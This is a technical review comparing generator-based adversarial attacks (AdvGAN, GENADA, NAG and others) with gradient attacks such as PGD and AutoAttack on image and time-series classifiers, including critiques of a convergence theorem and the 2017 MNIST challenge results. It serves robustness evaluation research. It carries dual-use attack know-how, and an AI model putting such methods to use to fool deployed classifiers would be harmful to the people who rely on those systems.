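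If we add an input B whose loss is δ and search for one perturbation to use on both inputs, the average loss is 0.25δ up to δ = 0.57 and 2δ − 1 after that. This average always rises with δ, so a search from 0 reaches δ = +1, where both inputs have a loss of 1. Pooling the inputs removes the trap because B's loss rises faster than A's falls.

The result depends on the mix of inputs. With three copies of A for every B, the average slope at 0 is negative and the shared search goes to −1, which is bad for B and not the best point for A. If B is pooled with an input C whose loss is −δ, any change that raises the loss on one lowers it on the other by the same amount. The table gives the average loss in each case.

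| Inputs | Separate search from 0 | One shared perturbation, searched from 0 | Exact maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A and one B | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Three A and one B | 0.625 | 0.125 | 1 |
| One B and one C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A generator can produce a different perturbation for each input. If it can tell B from C, it can output +1 for B and −1 for C, and its average loss is 1, the same as from optimising each input separately. If it confuses them 10% of the time, the average falls to 0.8. If it cannot tell them apart, the average is 0 whatever it outputs.

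But a generator that treats every input separately loses the benefit of pooling. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) shows that training a model on a single input, with the model's parameters as its output, is identical to ordinary gradient descent on that input. A generator flexible enough to handle A and B independently would follow A's slope to −1, just as PGD does.

Pooling can therefore smooth out poor local optima, but it weakens the attack where inputs need different changes and the generator cannot distinguish them. Ideally, the generator would first learn what the inputs have in common and specialise later, though training is not guaranteed to follow this order. In the example, the generator would move A to +1 along with B, and A's own slope would then keep it there.

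Amos suggests that amortisation trained directly on the objective should work best where a gradient method could already solve each problem from scratch, but that it may also do well where gradient methods do badly, because it can use information from other problems. He also notes that models which predict a solution in one pass tend to work best when solutions are predictable and have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image is within that range, but an ImageNet image is far above it.

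A gradient attack can get a similar smoothing effect without using other inputs. Schwinn and colleagues average the gradients at random points around the current one. For input A at δ = 0, the average gradient still points left if the window extends less than 0.8 on each side. A wider window includes enough of the steep climb to make it point right. In their experiments, attacks with averaged gradients had success rates 0.9% to 27.1% higher than the standard versions and were 35% faster on average.

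One drawback of smoothing, as Amos points out, is that it can move the global optimum. Still, a better gradient attack can also achieve part of what a generator might gain from pooling.

### The GENADA theorem

Baronov and colleagues go further and offer a theorem about how close a trained generator comes to the best perturbation for each input. It makes three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, so its gradient changes by at most K times the distance between two perturbations.
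- For any distance η above zero, some setting of the generator's weights brings its output within η of the best perturbation for every input at once.
- The training objective J, the average loss that the generator achieves, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. For some positive μ and all weights θ, ½‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ μ(J* − J(θ)), where J* is the best achievable value.

If training stops when the gradient of J has length at most g, the theorem states that

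average shortfall ≤ ½Kη² + g²/(2μ)

The shortfall is the difference between the maximum loss for an input and the loss the generator achieves. Part of it comes from the generator's inability to reproduce the best perturbations exactly, and the rest comes from unfinished training.

The first term is too small. For example, if the loss is δ on the interval from −1 to 1, its gradient is constant, so K is 0. A generator that outputs 0.9 instead of the best value, +1, has an η of 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.1, but the term allows a shortfall of 0. The error arises because one step in the proof uses smoothness to bound the generator's loss from above, when it needs a lower bound.

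The corrected bound has an extra term, η times the length of the gradient at the best perturbation. This term is zero if the best perturbation is in the interior of the box, because the gradient is zero at an interior optimum. The gradient is generally not zero at a corner, where gradient attacks usually finish. The shortfall still goes to zero as η and g do, but halving η may only halve the approximation error rather than quarter it.

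#### Smoothness and approximation

Input A breaks the smoothness assumption, since its slope jumps from −0.5 to 3 at a single point. Networks built from piecewise linear functions have many such kinks. Baronov and colleagues acknowledge this and point to smoother alternatives. In a network with erratic gradients, K could be so large that the bound is almost uninformative.

The approximation assumption relies on theorems that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but the best perturbation need not be a continuous function of the input. Suppose each input is a number t between −1 and 1, and the loss is tδ. The best perturbation is +1 for positive t and −1 for negative t, and at t = 0 every perturbation is equally good. An ordinary network's output changes continuously, so for some input near t = 0 it must differ from the best perturbation by about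 1 or more. Increasing the network's capacity therefore cannot bring η below 1.

The attack may still work well. For example, suppose a generator rises in a straight line from −1 at t = −0.1 to +1 at t = 0.1 and is constant outside that range. If all values of t are equally likely, its average shortfall is about 0.002, compared with an average maximum of 0.5. The shortfall is small because the generator is far from the best perturbation only when t is close to 0, where the choice of perturbation has little effect.

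A jump in the best perturbation causes a larger shortfall when the perturbations on both sides of it give a high loss and those in between give a low one. With a loss of δ² + tδ, the best perturbations are the same as before, but the loss at δ = 0 is zero. The same generator's average shortfall is now about 0.07, roughly 40 times as large, because its output passes through the low-loss region as it rises from −1 to +1. A steeper rise reduces the shortfall in both examples.

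Baronov and colleagues train the generator with tanh and replace it with sign when they run the attack. This switch would remove the problem here, because the sign of the generator's output jumps at exactly the right place. But the theorem bounds the loss of the generator as trained, so it doesn't cover the attack after the switch.

The choice of training method also matters when several perturbations tie for best. Amos notes that training on the loss works easily with several solutions, while training a model to reproduce known solutions can fail. If a teacher attack returns +1 for some inputs and −1 for others that look almost the same, the output that minimises squared error is their average. With the loss δ² + tδ, that average could be close to 0, the worst region of the box. This is a risk for the version of GENADA that learns to imitate I-FGSM.

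#### The condition on training

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires a large training gradient whenever the generator is far from its best performance. It allows multiple local maxima, as Baronov and colleagues note, but only if they are all equally good, because the gradient is zero at any maximum and the condition then forces J to equal J*. The theorem therefore assumes that training cannot get stuck in an inferior local maximum, which is one of the main ways a generator could fail.

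The tanh that keeps the generator's output inside the box is enough to break the condition. Suppose a generator has one weight θ and outputs tanh(θ), again with the loss δ. At θ = −3 it outputs −0.995, almost the worst possible value, but the training gradient is only 0.0099. The condition holds at this point only if μ is at most about 0.00002, and this limit shrinks toward zero as θ decreases, so no positive μ works everywhere.

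Baronov and colleagues cite research suggesting that very large networks often satisfy the condition during training, either locally or globally. The local version is more plausible, but it would only help a generator that was already close to a good solution.

The bound also leaves out the error that arises when a generator trained on a limited sample attacks new inputs. One of the datasets in Baronov and colleagues' experiments has only 50 training series. The theorem also includes no comparison with a gradient attack. Even if every assumption held, it would show that a well-trained generator can approach the exact maximum, which a successful search on each input also reaches.

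### What a discriminator adds

None of these arguments involves a discriminator. With one, the attacker trains the generator to maximise

average attack loss + λ · average realism score

where the realism score is higher when the discriminator mistakes altered pictures for real ones, and λ sets its weight. The added term draws the perturbation towards points in the ε-box that resemble natural pictures. Baronov and colleagues, who train without a discriminator, suggest adding one in future work to make their perturbations harder to notice.

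The realism term cannot raise the highest attack loss that the generator can attain. Without the term, the best weights are those with the highest attack loss, so adding it either leaves the choice unchanged or shifts it to weights with an equal or lower attack loss. Suppose one perturbation has an attack loss of 1.0 and a realism score of 0.2, and another has 0.7 and 0.8. With λ = 0.25, the totals are 1.05 and 0.90, so the attacker chooses the first. With λ = 1, they are 1.2 and 1.5, so the attacker chooses the second, which is more realistic but has an attack loss 0.3 lower.

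The same reasoning applies to other added objectives. Dong and colleagues add a term that favours spread-out distributions, because otherwise the best distribution would collapse onto a single perturbation. The spread gives a defender more varied examples to train on, but it cannot increase the maximum loss.

A generator whose pictures were perfectly realistic would fail as an attack. Suppose a generator reached the theoretical end of the GAN game, where its pictures are distributed exactly like real ones, and its perturbations were too small to change what any picture really shows. The classifier would then make mistakes on the altered pictures exactly as often as on real ones, so a classifier with 95% accuracy on real pictures would still have 95% accuracy under attack. Any generator that lowers this accuracy must leave some statistical trace that an ideal discriminator could detect. Actual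 discriminators are imperfect, so a generator may still fool both the discriminator and the classifier.

A discriminator may still raise the loss that training reaches. For input A, adding 0.6δ to the objective changes the slope at 0 from −0.5 to +0.1, so the search moves to +1 and reaches a loss of 1 instead of 0.5. A realism term could help a generator escape a poor local maximum in the same way, but only if its gradient points in a useful direction, and it would make escape harder if the gradient pointed the other way.

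Transfer is a second possible benefit. When a generator trains on a surrogate, the limit on its attack loss applies to the surrogate, and the most damaging perturbation there may work poorly on the real target. Suppose the two perturbations above, with surrogate losses of 1.0 and 0.7, have target losses of 0.2 and 0.6. A realism term that makes the generator choose the second perturbation would lower the surrogate loss but triple the target loss.

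## White-box experiments comparing generators with gradient attacks

Experiments can show whether generators find damaging points in the ε-box that gradient attacks miss, but the result depends heavily on which gradient attack is the baseline. Most early papers on generators used weak baselines or none.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, the best-known precursor of the GAN attacks, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a network without a discriminator to alter pictures so that a classifier would give them a chosen label. The training loss added the distance between the original and altered pictures, weighted by β, to the distance between the classifier's output and a desired output, which put the target label first and kept the other labels in their original order. The attack set no fixed limit on the changes, so β controlled their size only indirectly.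 On MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the digits looked less like the originals. On ImageNet, networks that redrew the whole picture reached the target label on 56.6% to 92.1% of test pictures, depending on the design and the label. Networks that only added a perturbation succeeded on 0.0% to 85.6%, and mostly learned to add the same pattern to every picture. Baluja and Fischer ran no gradient attack for comparison, so their results show that a network can learn to attack, but not that it does so better than FGSM or I-FGSM. They suggested adding a GAN discriminator in future work.

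### How AdvGAN works

AdvGAN, which Xiao and colleagues developed independently, has such a discriminator. It involves three networks: the generator G, the discriminator D and the target classifier f, whose weights stay fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. G receives a picture x and outputs a perturbation G(x).
2. D receives altered pictures x + G(x) and real pictures, and learns to tell them apart.
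3. f receives the altered pictures, and its scores show how close each one is to the target label.
4. Backpropagation through f and D gives the gradients that update G.

The generator minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β are weights. The first part, L_adv, measures how far the attack is from success. Xiao and colleagues used a margin loss from Carlini and Wagner, which is the highest score of any other label minus the target label's score, or zero if the target label is already ahead. If f scores the label "3" at 5.0 and the target "7" at 4.2, the loss is 0.8. Once "7" has the highest score, the loss is zero and this part stops influencing the generator on that picture.

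L_GAN is the standard GAN loss, with perturbed images in place of generated ones. It falls as D classifies more of them as real. L_hinge is the average of max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), so it penalises a perturbation only when its Euclidean length exceeds a threshold c.

This hinge limits the L2 norm, but Xiao and colleagues compared all their attacks under an L-infinity bound of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale on CIFAR-10. On an MNIST digit, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3 could change all 784 pixels by 0.107, which is within the bound, or nine pixels by 1.0, which is far outside it. A threshold c above 8.4, the L2 distance to a corner of the L-infinity box, would never affect a perturbation within the bound, while a lower one would penalize perturbations at the corners. Xiao and colleagues do not report c or how they brought the generator's output within the L-infinity bound.

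AdvGAN had a 99.3% success rate against an undefended Wide ResNet classifier for CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues give no figures for gradient attacks on the same undefended classifiers, so this result cannot show that AdvGAN outperforms those attacks. Their only direct white-box comparison of AdvGAN with PGD was in a public MNIST contest.

### What the ablation shows about the discriminator

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Xiao and colleagues trained two reduced versions of AdvGAN and tested them on MNIST within the bound of 0.3.

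| Training loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv plus the L2 norm of the perturbation | 86.2% |
| L_adv plus the L2 hinge | 91.1% |
| Full AdvGAN loss, including the GAN term | 98.3% |

Replacing the plain L2 penalty with the hinge raised the success rate by 4.9 percentage points. Adding the GAN term raised it by another 7.2 points, cutting failures from 8.9% to 1.7%.

The last two versions may differ in more than the discriminator. The hinge has a weight of 1 in the reduced version and β in the full version, and Xiao and colleagues do not report the value of β. If it was below 1, the full version also penalized large perturbations less, which could by itself have raised the success rate. They also don't name the target classifier or say how many times they trained each version, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

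The ablation also lacks an important control, a generator with a hard L-infinity limit trained on L_adv alone. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.3 has no reason to keep the perturbation's Euclidean length small. The plain L2 penalty pulls every perturbation towards zero, and the hinge does the same to any whose length exceeds c. The experiment therefore suggests that a discriminator helps a generator that already has an L2 penalty, but doesn't show that it would help one without.

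A realism term cannot raise the highest attack loss a generator can attain, so any real gain in the ablation must come from better training. Such a gain could arise if the discriminator's gradient moved the generator away from a poor local maximum or counteracted the L2 penalty.

### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on classifiers with three defences, all of which train the classifier on adversarial examples. One uses FGSM examples, another adds FGSM examples made on other networks, and the third uses the iterative method of Mądry and colleagues. They compared AdvGAN with FGSM and an optimisation attack from Carlini and Wagner. The results for the iterative defence were:

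| Defended classifier | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of classifier and defence. The exception was MNIST model B with the iterative defence, where FGSM succeeded on 9.0% of the examples and AdvGAN on 6.6%.

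However, none of these attacks used the defended classifier's gradients. Xiao and colleagues made the examples on the original, undefended classifier, then tested them on an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture. They describe this as a weaker threat model, in which the attacker does not know about the defence. The experiment therefore measures transfer between two versions of a classifier, although they label it "semi-whitebox". It doesn't show which attack would be most effective with access to the defended classifier's gradients.

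The pattern of results also fits a transfer test. FGSM beat the optimisation attack in 6 of the 15 combinations, which would be surprising if both attacks had been computed on the classifier under test. The optimisation attack looks for a small perturbation that just reaches the target label on the original classifier. With the margin setting that Xiao and colleagues used, going further does not improve its objective, so a slightly different classifier can easily label the result correctly. AdvGAN trained with the same margin setting, but its generator uses the same weights for every picture and cannot stop exactly at the boundary each time. It probably overshot on many pictures, which may have helped its examples fool the second classifier.

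The comparison also leaves out PGD. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they excluded images that the defended classifier already got wrong. This could matter for the CIFAR-10 figures, since the network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified 12.7% of clean images.

### Generators of universal perturbations

Two other generator papers from 2018 included an iterative baseline, but mainly for finding a universal perturbation, a single δ that an attacker adds to every picture. The standard method at the time, UAP, built one by going through a set of pictures and adding up perturbations made for each.

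Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator to turn a fixed pattern of random numbers into a universal perturbation for ImageNet classifiers. They scaled down any perturbation that exceeded the budget. With an L-infinity budget of 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, the generator changed VGG-16's predicted label for 83.7% of pictures, compared with 78.8% for UAP. On VGG-19 the figures were 80.1% and 77.8%. Under an L2 bound, the generator's rate was higher than UAP's on both of these classifiers but lower on ResNet-152, at 79.5% compared with 88.5%.

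In these comparisons, the generator and the iterative method each had to find one perturbation δ for a whole dataset, so they don't test a generator against PGD on individual pictures. A more direct gradient baseline would have been PGD on a single shared δ, using the average gradient over batches of pictures.

Poursaeed and colleagues also trained generators that output a perturbation for each input picture. At the same L-infinity budget, the generators fooled VGG-16 on 80.8% of pictures, VGG-19 on 84.1% and Inception v3 on 98.3%. Poursaeed and colleagues reported no success rates for a gradient attack on individual pictures, and compared their method with Carlini and Wagner's only on speed.

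On VGG-16, the generator that received the image did 2.9 points worse than the universal attack. It should have done at least as well, because it could have ignored the image and always output the best universal perturbation. Another generator had found better perturbations under the same L-infinity bound, which suggests that the shortfall came from training rather than from the bound. But in targeted attacks on Inception v3, access to the image helped a great deal. Over ten randomly chosen target labels, the average success rate was 89.1% for generators that received the image and 52.0% for universal perturbations.

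Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss when training the universal generator, but found that it "led to sub-optimal results". They give no figures and the task was different, but the finding is another reason not to assume from AdvGAN's ablation that a discriminator strengthens an attack.

*NAG*, by Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, trains a generator to produce many universal perturbations, whereas a universal generator with a fixed input produces only one. NAG's generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation, so each new set of numbers gives a different one. The target classifier, with fixed weights, replaces the discriminator. One part of the loss lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label. The other rewards the generator when two different perturbations, added to the same picture, lead to different classifier outputs. Without this second part,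 the generator might produce only a few effective perturbations.

With an L-infinity budget of 10, NAG beat UAP in five of six white-box comparisons on ImageNet classifiers. The largest gain was on GoogLeNet, where NAG fooled the classifier on 90.4% of pictures, compared with 78.9% for UAP. The exception was VGG-16, where NAG averaged 77.6% and UAP reached 78.3%. NAG's figures are averages over 100 perturbations, and on VGG-16 the fooling rates had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so some of its perturbations probably did better than UAP's. NAG also caused more varied mistakes. On VGG-F, 95% of the predictions under NAG's attack were spread over 257 labels, compared with 173 for UAP.

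Mopuri and colleagues also measured how much the attack depends on training data. Against ResNet-152, the success rate was 61.5% with 1,000 training images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. PGD needs no training images when it attacks a single input directly, so an attacker with little data would have a strong reason to prefer it.

A single NAG generator trained on seven classifiers at once fooled them on 80.1% of images on average. Separate generators for each classifier averaged 88.0%, so sharing perturbations across classifiers lowered the rate by about 8 points. A similar loss occurs when inputs that need different changes share a perturbation.

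Early targeted attacks also needed a separate generator for each target label, or 1,000 to cover ImageNet. Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) removed this requirement in *CAG* by giving the generator the target label as an extra input. They still credit iterative attacks such as I-FGSM and PGD with state-of-the-art attack performance, and argue for their own generator on the basis of its speed, lower memory use, resistance to defences and better transfer.

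### The gradient baseline in 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 are now history, because researchers have since adopted much stronger tests. The usual one in 2025 and 2026 is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. Besides its adaptive step size, this version of PGD uses momentum, as *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) explains.
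- A targeted Auto-PGD with a loss based on the gap between the scores of different labels. The loss divides this gap by the spread of the scores, so a classifier cannot weaken the attack by rescaling them.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary, or FAB, which looks for a nearby point where the classifier's label changes.
- Square Attack, which searches at random and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. The variety helps expose gradient masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that Square Attack can succeed even where a classifier's gradients are misleading.

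AutoAttack can be much stronger than ordinary PGD. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A generator that reduced the classifier's accuracy to 45% would beat PGD by more than six points but still be weaker than AutoAttack, the standard test.

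In the same experiments, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on clean pictures and 0.00% under AutoAttack. AdvGAN's replayed examples succeeded only 16.03% and 14.26% of the time on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Xiao and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. These were different classifiers, and FGSM training does not always fail so completely, but the contrast shows that the success rate in a replay test is a poor measure of how many adversarial examples the L-infinity box contains when that rate is low.

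Against undefended classifiers, a generator can improve little on AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced nearly all classifiers without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy.

AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) evaluated a defence that includes steps outside the classifier, and adapted two attacks to the whole defence. PGD with gradients averaged over random transformations reduced robust accuracy more than AutoAttack did. A generator that outperformed AutoAttack on such a defence might therefore still be weaker than a gradient attack designed for that defence.

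Adversarial Transformation Networks, AdvGAN, Generative Adversarial Perturbations and NAG all predate AutoAttack. The 2026 experiments with GENADA, the attack on time series, use FGSM and I-FGSM as gradient baselines. None of these studies therefore shows whether a generator can match AutoAttack on a robust classifier.

### GENADA on time series

Unlike most of the earlier papers, Baronov and colleagues compare their generator with an iterative gradient attack on individual inputs. They train the generator to make a binary classifier give the wrong label while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Training uses the classifier's gradients, so the attack is semi-white-box, although they describe their scenario as black-box.

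The basic version, GENADA, produces a perturbation in one pass. The iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator repeatedly to the altered series, and each of its T steps can change a value by at most ε/T. Computing gradients through all T steps during training would use a lot of memory, so Baronov and colleagues compute them only for the last three. They begin with a three-step attack and add one step per epoch until they reach T.

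The experiments use three small datasets. PowerCons has 180 training and 180 test series of 144 values each, GunPoint has 50 and 150 series of 150 values, and Strawberry has 613 and 370 series of 235 values. The target classifiers are an LSTM, which reads the series one value at a time; PatchTST, a transformer; and ResCNN, a convolutional network. Baronov and colleagues normalised the data and set ε between 0.3 and 0.4, without saying which value they used in each setting. Because ε is on the scale of the normalised series, these values are not comparable with 0.3 on MNIST.

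I-FGSM took ten steps. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test series whose predicted label changed.

| Dataset and target | FGSM | I-FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
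| GunPoint, PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

The better of the two generator versions beats FGSM in eight of the nine settings but beats I-FGSM in only three. If Baronov and colleagues had compared their generators only with FGSM, the results would have clearly favored the generators. On GunPoint with ResCNN, for example, GENADA is 81 points ahead of FGSM but 12 points behind I-FGSM.

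Even the count of three favors the generators, because Baronov and colleagues tested five generator architectures and the table shows only the best result in each setting. Choosing the better of GENADA and iGENADA adds another selection. They measured the fooling rates on test series, so some of the highest figures may be partly due to chance. A fairer comparison would also allow I-FGSM several step sizes and restarts, or choose the generator on separate data.

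The generator's three wins also vary widely in size. On Strawberry, its lead is 0.4 points with ResCNN, or one or two of the 370 test series, and 5.8 points with PatchTST, or about 21 series. The PatchTST result is the best evidence for the generator, because I-FGSM was working reasonably well there and Strawberry has the most training data.

#### The PowerCons result with an LSTM

The largest win, on PowerCons with an LSTM, mainly shows that the baseline failed. Ten-step I-FGSM fooled the classifier on 11.3% of the series, while a single FGSM step fooled it on 36.1%. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes FGSM as a lower bound on attack strength, so a ten-step attack that does much worse has a problem. An attacker who ran both and kept the better result would reach at least 36.1%.

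Small steps could be part of the explanation. Baronov and colleagues allow step sizes from ε/10 upwards for a ten-step attack. With steps of ε/10, a value reaches the ε limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. If the gradient's sign changes and three of the ten steps go the other way, the value moves by only 0.4ε. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in one step. An LSTM whose gradient changes direction often could therefore resist the small steps but remain vulnerable to FGSM. Poor local maxima or an error in the attack could have the same effect.

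iGENADA's fooling rate of 67.4% does prove something. If the budgets were the same, at least 67.4% of the series had an adversarial example inside the box, and I-FGSM missed most of them. The result might reflect the benefit of pooling inputs, which in theory can carry a generator past poor local maxima. But GENADA, which also pools inputs, reached only 18.5% and did worse than FGSM. Random restarts, larger steps or Auto-PGD would show whether the generator found points that a competent gradient search cannot.

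The PowerCons setting with the LSTM is enough to reverse the overall ranking. The better generator version averages 81.6% across all nine settings, and I-FGSM averages 79.9%. Without that one setting, I-FGSM leads by 88.4% to 83.4%.

Extra iterations did not reliably help the generators either. iGENADA did better than GENADA in four of the nine settings and worse in all three Strawberry settings. On Strawberry with ResCNN, its fooling rate was 53.0%, compared with 97.3% for single-pass GENADA. A gradient attack gets new information about the classifier at each step, whereas a trained generator receives only the altered series and has to rely on what it learned in training.

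### Training a generator to imitate I-FGSM

Baronov and colleagues also trained generators by distillation, in which one system learns to reproduce another's output. They ran I-FGSM once on every training series and stored the perturbations. They then trained a generator, the "student", to minimise the squared difference between its perturbations and the stored ones. After the I-FGSM run, training needed no access to the classifier's gradients.

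Results depended on the quality of the stored perturbations and the amount of data. On Strawberry, the best students had fooling rates close to those of their teacher, I-FGSM. On GunPoint, which has only 50 training series, the best students kept most of I-FGSM's fooling rate, but weaker architectures lost much of it. On PowerCons with the LSTM, the students learned from the faulty I-FGSM attack, which Baronov and colleagues call a weak teacher.

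The paper states that a perfectly distilled student cannot exceed its teacher's fooling rate. Yet students with the S4 architecture beat their teacher, I-FGSM, on two of the three Strawberry targets. This was possible because those students were imperfect copies, and a student's errors can make a perturbation either more or less damaging.

This could happen because the student can train with a smaller budget than it uses in the attack. Suppose I-FGSM changes a value by 0.15 within a budget of 0.30. A student trained with a budget of 0.15 has to use nearly all of it to match that change. When the attacker raises the student's budget to 0.30, the same output changes the value by nearly 0.30, almost twice as much as I-FGSM did. The student's perturbation stays within the L-infinity bound but moves closer to a corner of the box. Baronov and colleagues do not say whether this explains the two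 wins. An attacker could test the idea without a generator by enlarging I-FGSM's perturbations until they use the full budget.

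## A public contest: the MNIST challenge of 2017 and its later results

AdvGAN's best-known result comes from a contest that other researchers scored. In the summer of 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST classifier to resist PGD, kept its weights secret and invited anyone to attack it by changing each pixel by at most 0.3.

### How the contest worked

The target was a small network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer. The organisers published its architecture, their training code and two finished networks, one trained like the target and one trained on ordinary digits. In the paper behind the contest, Mądry and colleagues explain that the first of these differed from the target only in its random initial weights. Entrants had no access to the target's gradients, but they could train as many near-copies of it as they liked.

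An entry was a single file with altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test digits. The organisers ran a script to check that every pixel was between 0 and 1 and within 0.3 of its original value. They then measured the secret network's accuracy on the altered digits, and the entry that reduced accuracy the most ranked first. They also published a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights file, which lets anyone confirm that the network released later is the one the entrants attacked.

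These checks make the ranking stronger evidence than a table that authors compile themselves. For example, AdvGAN's training loss limits only the L2 norm, but an entry that broke the L-infinity bound could not have been ranked. Every entry was also tested on the same network and digits, with the same scoring code. Researchers' own tests can mislead even when the researchers try to be thorough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences that had already been tested against attacks designed to break them.

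Outside checking covers the scores, but not which attacks appear on the leaderboard. Nobody had to enter a strong gradient attack, and the organisers promised a place only to entries that beat all the others, with possible exceptions for new types of attack.

### The black-box ranking

The table gives the full ranking. The margin loss is from Carlini and Wagner, and model B is a network from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

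| Attack | Surrogate | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | Not stated | 92.76% |
| PGD | Three independently trained robust copies | 93.54% |
| FGSM, margin loss | Model B | 94.36% |
| FGSM, margin loss | Public ordinary network | 96.08% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | Public ordinary network | 96.81% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels | Public robust network | 97.33% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | Public robust network | 97.66% |
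| PGD, cross-entropy | Public robust network | 97.79% |

AdvGAN won by 0.78 percentage points, or 78 digits out of 10,000. The gap is probably not due to which digits happened to be in the test set. Even if AdvGAN and the runner-up had fooled entirely different digits, the gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, and any overlap would raise that number.

The choice of surrogate is a more serious problem, because it changed the gradient scores by more than the winning margin. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 97.79% with the public robust network as surrogate and at 96.81% with the ordinary one, a difference of 0.98 points. For FGSM with the margin loss, switching from the public ordinary network to model B lowered accuracy by 1.72 points. PGD on three robust copies lowered accuracy by 4.25 points more than PGD on the public robust network, although the two entries may also have differed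 in loss or number of steps.

More computation on one surrogate helped much less. Mądry and colleagues attacked a robust MNIST network with adversarial examples computed on an independently trained copy. The network's accuracy was 96.0% against a single run of 40 PGD steps and 95.7% against 20 runs of 100 steps, a difference of only 0.3 points for fifty times as many steps.

Xiao and colleagues do not name the surrogate they used for their contest entry. In other black-box experiments they trained a surrogate to copy the target's outputs, updating it alternately with the generator, but they don't say whether they did so here. AdvGAN's lead could therefore come from the generator, the surrogate or both. Separating the two effects would require training AdvGAN against the same three robust copies that the runner-up attacked with PGD.

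AdvGAN's entry is dated 25 September 2017, eleven days after the organisers extended the deadline. They stopped accepting black-box entries on 15 October and released the secret weights on 19 October, so later transfer attacks could not be entered. AdvGAN is still first in the ranking, which has not changed since 2017.

### AdvGAN's white-box score and the later leaderboard

Xiao and colleagues also attacked the public robust network, this time with access to its gradients while training the generator. AdvGAN reduced the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack and 93.66% for PGD. These scores are self-reported. In November 2017, the organisers opened a separate white-box leaderboard for the secret network, whose weights were now public.

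| Attack | Public network, tested by Xiao and colleagues | Secret network, contest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| FGSM, margin loss | 96.29% | 96.40% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, no restarts reported | 93.66% | 92.52% (100 steps) |
| PGD, margin loss, no restarts reported | 93.79% | 93.04% (100 steps) |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 50 random restarts | – | 89.62% |
| Optimisation attack | 91.69% | – |
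| AdvGAN | 88.93% | – |
| Best entry, Guided Local Attack (2021) | – | 88.00% |

The two columns describe different networks, so a small difference between them does not show which attack is stronger. FGSM with cross-entropy involves no random choices, yet its results in the two columns differ by 1.13 points. AdvGAN's 88.93% is only 0.69 points below the 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts, which is too small a gap to show that AdvGAN is the stronger attack.

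Within the first column, AdvGAN leads PGD by 4.73 points, or 473 digits. Xiao and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps or restarts, but their 93.66% is close to what a single run achieves. On their own robust network, Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of each:

| PGD steps | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Longer runs and restarts together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, most of AdvGAN's lead over PGD. Restarts contributed more than extra steps did.

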